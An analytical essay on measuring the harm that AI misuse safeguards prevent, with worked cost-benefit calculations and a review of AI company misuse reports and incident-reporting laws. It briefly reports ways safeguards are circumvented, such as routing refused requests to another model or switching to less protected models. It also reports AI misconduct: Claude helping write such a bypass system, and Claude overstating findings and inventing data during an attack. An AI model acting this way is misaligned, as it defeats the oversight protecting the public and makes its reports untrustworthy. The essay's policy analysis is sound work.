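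This "world avoided" is convincing because scientists can check the same kind of model against observed ozone. The assumption about human behavior is weaker. The United States had already banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in 1978, so production might have grown more slowly than 3% even without a treaty. An estimate for an AI safeguard would need even more guesses about behavior and would have no reliable chemistry to build on.

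The US Army Corps of Engineers calculates the damage its dams and levees prevent each year. Engineers know how much water came down a river, so they can work out how high it would have risen without the defences. They then estimate the damage that flooding to that height would have done to nearby buildings. For the Mississippi flood of 2011, they estimated that the defences prevented more than $230 billion in damage.

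Critics since the geographer Gilbert White in the 1940s have pointed out that levees encourage people to build on flood plains, so some of the houses that the Army Corps of Engineers counts as saved would not have been there without the levee. Even so, the Corps starts from a flood that everyone can see. An AI company can find some attempted attacks in its logs, but it has no equivalent of the Corps's tables for estimating how much damage each would have done.

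Countries that prepared less for the Year 2000 problem served as a comparison group for those that prepared more. American companies and government agencies spent roughly $100 billion preparing their computers, while countries such as Italy started late and spent much less. Few serious failures followed anywhere. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending in English-speaking countries had therefore been unnecessary.

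Defenders replied that the countries weren't really comparable. Some relied less on old, custom-made software, and all of them could use corrected programs that suppliers had developed for customers elsewhere. Some failures were also hard to see. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages after the date change and gave about 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed for months. The comparison still counts against the most expensive preparations, because the late starters should have had much more trouble if the danger had been as great as some people feared.

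Similar spillovers occur between AI companies. If one company's monitoring exposes a criminal group and its rivals ban the group too, comparing the companies will understate what the monitoring achieved.

### Multiplying the chain

When nobody can observe the missing world, an analyst can break averted harm into parts and estimate each one:

averted harm = attempts × share blocked × share with no substitute × rise in chance of success × damage per success

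The share with no substitute accounts for displacement, which is when blocked people get the same help elsewhere. The rise in the chance of success is the uplift. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to get help with an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguard blocks 95% of the attempts, half of the blocked people can't get the same help elsewhere, and the help would have raised their chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

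1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.0001 × $10 billion = $475 million a year

This figure is an average over many years. The safeguard would prevent one attack about every 21 years, so nobody could check the figure against a single year's events.

The friction is easier to calculate. A classifier that wrongly blocks 100,000 sessions a day blocks 36.5 million a year. If each mistake costs the user $5, or ten minutes at $30 an hour, the total is about $183 million. The safeguard's net benefit is then $292 million, before subtracting what the company pays to run it.

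That verdict depends on guesses, and the hardest is probably how much the chance of success rises. For counterterrorism, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart avoided this kind of guess by calculating how large the unknown number would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs. Readers can then judge whether a number that large is plausible without knowing the true one. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart estimated that the increase in American spending on homeland security after 2001 would break even only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year like the failed car bombing in Times Square, or more than four a day.

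Break-even analysis can also show that a safeguard is worth its cost. In 2008, Mueller and Stewart calculated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, a bargain by American regulators' standards, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million per life saved.

For the AI safeguard, the calculation is:

break-even rise = $183 million ÷ (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.5 × $10 billion) ≈ 0.00004

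The safeguard breaks even if it prevents AI from adding about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 26,000, to each attempt's chance of success. No uplift trial could detect such a small change directly, but a trial can estimate how many times more likely success is with AI. An analyst can then estimate the increase by combining that ratio with a guess about the chance of success without AI.

If the chance of success without AI is 1 in 10,000 and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as Hong and colleagues estimated for lab tasks, AI raises the chance by 0.004 percentage points. That is almost exactly the break-even point. At the top of their range, 2.62 times, the safeguard averts about $770 million a year. At the bottom, AI makes attackers less likely to succeed, so blocking their use of it raises their chance of success. The estimate from the largest lab trial so far is therefore too uncertain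 to show whether this imaginary safeguard is worth its friction.

Being able to finish lab tasks also doesn't mean someone could carry out an attack. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to finish the lab tasks. The forecast risk would little more than double, partly because it also covered accidental releases. The forecasters' judgment wasn't perfect, as they had expected 27% of the AI group to finish in the original trial.

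### How one assumption can reverse the verdict

Changing a single number in the example is often enough to make the safeguard a bad bargain, or a much better one.

| Changed assumption | Harm averted a year | Friction a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $475 million | $183 million | gains $292 million |
| 100 attempts instead of 1,000 | $48 million | $183 million | loses $135 million |
| 10% have no substitute instead of 50% | $95 million | $183 million | loses $88 million |
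| A mistaken block costs $15 instead of $5 | $475 million | $548 million | loses $73 million |
| An attack does $100 billion of damage | $4.75 billion | $183 million | gains $4.57 billion |
| 85% fewer mistaken blocks | $475 million | $27 million | gains $448 million |

An estimate becomes less certain when several of its inputs are doubtful, as happened with the estimates of lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose the number of attempts, the share with no substitute, the rise in the chance of success and the damage could each be three times too high or too low. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the averted harm could range from $6 million to $38 billion. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so a more realistic range is about $50 million to $4.3 billion, which still includes values above and below the break-even point.

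The safeguard may be worth keeping even if its benefit is uncertain. Suppose the rise in the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 percentage points. In the first case the safeguard averts $48 million a year and isn't worth its friction. In the second it averts $4.75 billion. The average is $2.4 billion, so the safeguard is a good bet despite a 50% chance that it will be a waste. A company that published only its most likely estimate would hide this.

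An analyst should also apply the formula to each setting of a safeguard. In the earlier example of a wider safety margin, the classifier caught 95% of misuse instead of 90% but blocked twice as many harmless sessions. With the numbers used here, the narrower setting averts $450 million in harm and costs users $91 million. Widening the margin averts another $25 million and costs them another $91 million. The wider setting still averts more harm than it costs overall, but the extra margin is worth its cost only if a successful attack would do more than about $37 billion of damage.

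## What AI companies have offered as proof

The benefit of a safeguard depends on how many people try to misuse the model and what they do after the safeguard stops them. AI companies know more about this than anyone else and have begun to publish some of what they know. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the least informative about averted harm.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
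|---|---|---|
| Counts of blocks and bans | That a safeguard is switched on and stopping something | Whether the people it stopped were dangerous |
| Case studies | That certain people tried to misuse a model, and what the company did | How typical they are, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Outside review | Whether a company's account matches its records | Anything the reviewers weren't allowed to see |
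| Incident data | Whether known harm rises or falls when safeguards change | Harm that nobody traced or reported |

Complete incident data would be the most useful, but hardly any exists yet. None of these kinds of evidence can replace uplift trials or let-through tests, which try to measure what would happen without a safeguard.

### Why a count of blocks isn't a count of harms averted

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the six months before. The increase could mean that misuse grew, that Anthropic got better at finding it, or that the same people opened new accounts after each ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba copying Claude's abilities through nearly 5,000 fake accounts. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the people using them quickly moved to a second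 set. One operation can therefore add thousands of bans to the total without being stopped.

Counts of blocked requests are also weak evidence that a safeguard works. A person who rewords one request 50 times can cause 50 blocks, and a company can raise its total by blocking more borderline requests, even if it catches no more misusers. An effective safeguard may also have a low count, because attackers may stop trying once they learn that the model always refuses them.

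### The five biology cases

Anthropic published its misuse report on September 10, 2026. The report is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and covers activity that staff found between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraudulent dating apps to missile design. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

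Five of the cases involve biology. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone involved intended harm, and it calls them working scientists. The table shows how differently the cases turned out.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
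| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing help with written results |
| Bird flu | Kept the work off stronger models, according to Anthropic | Weeks of planning and data analysis from weaker models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Didn't block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Let most of it through | Research help |
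| Redesigned toxins | Let most of it through | Research help and progress reports |

The chikungunya application proposed changes that could have made the virus more dangerous, and the work was meant for a military research institute. After the classifier blocked the requests in May, Anthropic's staff traced them to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The staff banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies.

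The platform's operator returned within days. The platform's developers had also set up a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of that system. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say which model received the requests or whether it answered them.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical and says it was limited because these models are weak. It credits its classifiers with keeping the researcher away from stronger ones. The classifiers may be the reason, but price or habit could also explain the choice, since Anthropic describes no attempt by this researcher to use a stronger model.

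Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. They let through most of the venom and toxin work because it came from trained scientists studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Those bans show that it can enforce a rule about location, which is much easier than recognising a weapons programme.

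### What the cases show about averted harm

Anthropic can evidently find worrying biology research when it looks. In one search covering 30 days, its staff found about 35 research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, though most were ordinary civilian science. But the company can't know how many it missed, and in the chikungunya case the platform's users kept accessing Claude through partners whose data Anthropic didn't store. These gaps support its argument for data retention.

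The chikungunya case is better evidence that the block moved the work elsewhere than that it prevented harm. The block kept the scientists from getting Claude's help with one document, which they could have written themselves or with the other model. Anthropic later found that the research was still advancing.

In a case outside biology, researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, they gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards worked, but some of their benefit was lost because the researchers could switch to Opus 4.6, a less protected model that Anthropic was also selling.

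Apart from one copying campaign, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models to include in its report. This is weaker evidence for their safeguards than it sounds, because Mythos was open only to selected organisations and the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months covered.

Other cases in the report describe harm that had already happened. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and the personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. A ban may have protected future victims, but publishing the case is useful mainly because it links the fraud to an AI model, which few of the victims could have done themselves.

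Anthropic doesn't estimate how much harm it averted. It says the biology cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted this caveat in their Axios article, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

### Alarm and disbelief

Two former officials who read the report before its release were alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw American defences against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under President Obama, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

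Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz that Anthropic doesn't know whether the research was meant for weapons.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so there are good reasons to study them, and the American military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz said the scientists might have concealed their identities to keep a weapons project secret, or just to get the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate research.

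Others objected that outsiders can't check any of it. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user of the social network X who complained that journalists were uncritically repeating claims "that cannot be verified". One anonymous post is weak evidence of public opinion, but the criticism is fair. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying people who may be innocent could put them in danger. That is a good reason, but readers still have to trust Anthropic's account.

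Some of the coverage also claimed more than Anthropic had. Headlines credited the company with blocking possible efforts to build biological weapons, and the subheading of Gounder's otherwise careful article says it blocked "five concerning chats". The classifiers clearly blocked requests in only one of the five cases. Others exaggerated the NSA's claim about 54 plots in the same way.

### The dispute over AI-run espionage

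Security researchers questioned an earlier Anthropic report in November 2025. The company said hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and stolen information from several. It said Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the technical steps, with people stepping in mainly to approve or correct its work.

DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* summarises the objections. Independent researchers said that AI agents couldn't yet complete such long tasks without human help, and that the hackers had used familiar tools for which defences already existed. Anthropic itself said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. The company didn't name the victims or explain how it had found the attacks and linked them to China.

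The objection about ability no longer holds after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. But the break-in doesn't prove that Anthropic described the 2025 attacks accurately, and the evidence missing from that account has still not appeared. The break-in was easier to believe because Hugging Face announced it five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

### What outsiders can check

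Anthropic's cybersecurity cases from September 2026 are easier to check than its biology cases. For several, it published web domains or network addresses the attackers used, so security companies can search for them in their records. In one Russian espionage case, Microsoft had already described the same method of attack in July. An independent match like this is good evidence that an attack took place, though it can't show how many further attacks a ban prevented.

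In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to governments. Microsoft already tracked these groups through its security work, so the companies could identify them by combining their evidence instead of relying on chatbot conversations alone. OpenAI said its models had given the hackers only limited help.

Misuse that ends up in public is even easier to check. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert propaganda campaigns and rated how far each had spread on a six-point scale. None scored above two. Other researchers could look at the posts and dispute the ratings. In January 2025 Google's threat researchers made the similarly modest claim that government-backed hackers were using Gemini to work faster but hadn't gained new abilities from it.

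A company that reports little effect from misuse is more believable than one that reports narrowly preventing a disaster, because it has less to gain from the claim. It still has something to gain, since the finding makes its product look safe.

### What incident-reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents.

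| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

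Two law firm publications, McGuireWoods (2025) and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), set out the American rules. The European duty covers general-purpose models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A voluntary European code adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin in August 2026.

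The American definitions are narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Even when reporting is required, a California report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

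At a hearing in August, an official from California's emergency office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in voluntarily and then asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

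These laws were written to record failures, so they provide little evidence about safeguards that work. Companies have nothing to report when a classifier stops a would-be poisoner, or when it misses one whose plan fails for another reason. California will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York's AI office will start reporting to the governor and legislature in 2028. If the first summaries contain few or no incidents, the high reporting threshold may be the reason.

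### Learning from near misses

The aviation industry collects reports of accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

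The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

AI companies have near misses too. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). An outsider could hardly have discovered this, and other developers could have checked their own systems for the same gap. But the disclosure also led to a headline about bioweapon filters being off. NASA's promise to remove names matters because a company that expects such headlines has a reason to keep quiet.

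Arnold and Llerena want AI laws to cover unexpected events and safety failures even when nobody is hurt. They suggest a short notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports.

Near-miss reports would help companies fix safeguards, but they couldn't show how often safeguards fail. People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports may only mean that they trust the reporting system more. An attacker who finds a gap will also try to keep it open, unlike a pilot who makes an honest mistake and wants the plane to land safely.

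### Opening the records

Outside reviewers can check a company's claims only if the company lets them see the relevant records. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and another research group, Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, the groups' review covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The researchers could establish a good deal about what the models did, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident.

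Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that governments should let companies design their own safety practices but have the power to verify the companies' claims. For averted harm, an inspector could draw a random sample of blocked requests and bans instead of accepting cases the company picked. The inspector could publish how many looked dangerous, how many were mistakes and how many were too ambiguous to judge.

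Companies could publish their false positives without waiting for an inspector. Suppose a company announces 100,000 blocks, and experts review a random sample of 1,000 and judge 990 harmless. Readers could then estimate that about 99,000 of the blocks interrupted legitimate users and only about 1,000 may have involved misuse.

Authorities could also report what happened to the cases companies referred to them. Koblentz would want to know a scientist's publications, funding and institutional links before judging whether research belonged to a weapons programme, and governments can investigate these much more easily than an AI company can. They could publish each year how many referrals they investigated, how many led to charges and how many turned out to be innocent. But investigations may take years, and an agency that wants to look effective may exaggerate its successes.

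### Stating the test in advance

A company with many statistics can usually find one that has improved. Medical researchers had a similar problem, and since 2005 leading journals have required them to register a trial's main measure of success before the trial starts. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease, for which registration became a requirement in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes may have contributed, but the difference suggests that some of the earlier successes came from choosing the measure after the trial.

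An AI company could do the same before introducing a scam classifier. It might predict that traced scams per million users will fall by a fifth within six months, and deposit the prediction and the method for counting scams with an outside body. If scams didn't fall, the company couldn't easily report the number of blocked messages instead. This wouldn't work for biological attacks, which are too rare to count. For those, a company could register the design of an uplift trial and the results that would lead it to loosen or tighten the safeguard.

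### How much to keep secret

Publishing more evidence can help people who misuse AI. Zhipu's researchers were already comparing companies' safeguards and moving to weaker ones, and a detailed account of what each classifier misses would save people like them time. The most dangerous details to publish are methods that work, such as the wording that gets past a safeguard. Publishing error rates, sample sizes and the number of confirmed referrals reveals much less. A company can also fix a weakness before publishing it.

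Privacy is harder to protect because case studies come from people's conversations. Anthropic writes that scientists who use Claude inadvertently disclose secrets that could help governments defend against threats. This gives a biologist with unpublished ideas and no bad intentions a reason to avoid Claude. Giving inspectors access to conversations would expose more people's work to strangers, so inspectors should see small random samples without names wherever possible.

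California's law keeps trade secrets and information that could endanger security out of the public summaries, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. Some exception of this kind is necessary, but a company could use a broad one to hide an embarrassing error rate. An inspector who has seen the full record could at least check whether the company had a legitimate reason for leaving information out.

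### What a credible claim would include

To claim that a safeguard prevented harm in a particular case, a company needs evidence for each step between the request and the harm. The chikungunya case shows that much of this evidence can be missing even when a classifier works as intended.

| What the claim needs | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| The person could and would have caused harm | The subject of the research and its military link, but no claim of intent |
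| The model would have made harm more likely | No estimate of how much help Claude would have given |
| The person couldn't get similar help elsewhere | The platform sent refused requests to another company's model |
| Somebody independent has confirmed the account | Anthropic told governments, but no outcome is public |
| The benefit justifies the friction | No count of harmless requests blocked by the same classifier |

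Anthropic's evidence supports the smaller claim that its classifier blocked a request for help with a worrying grant application and its staff then uncovered a platform they hadn't known about. The discovery may matter more than the blocked request, because other companies and governments can act on it even if the scientists have stopped using Claude.
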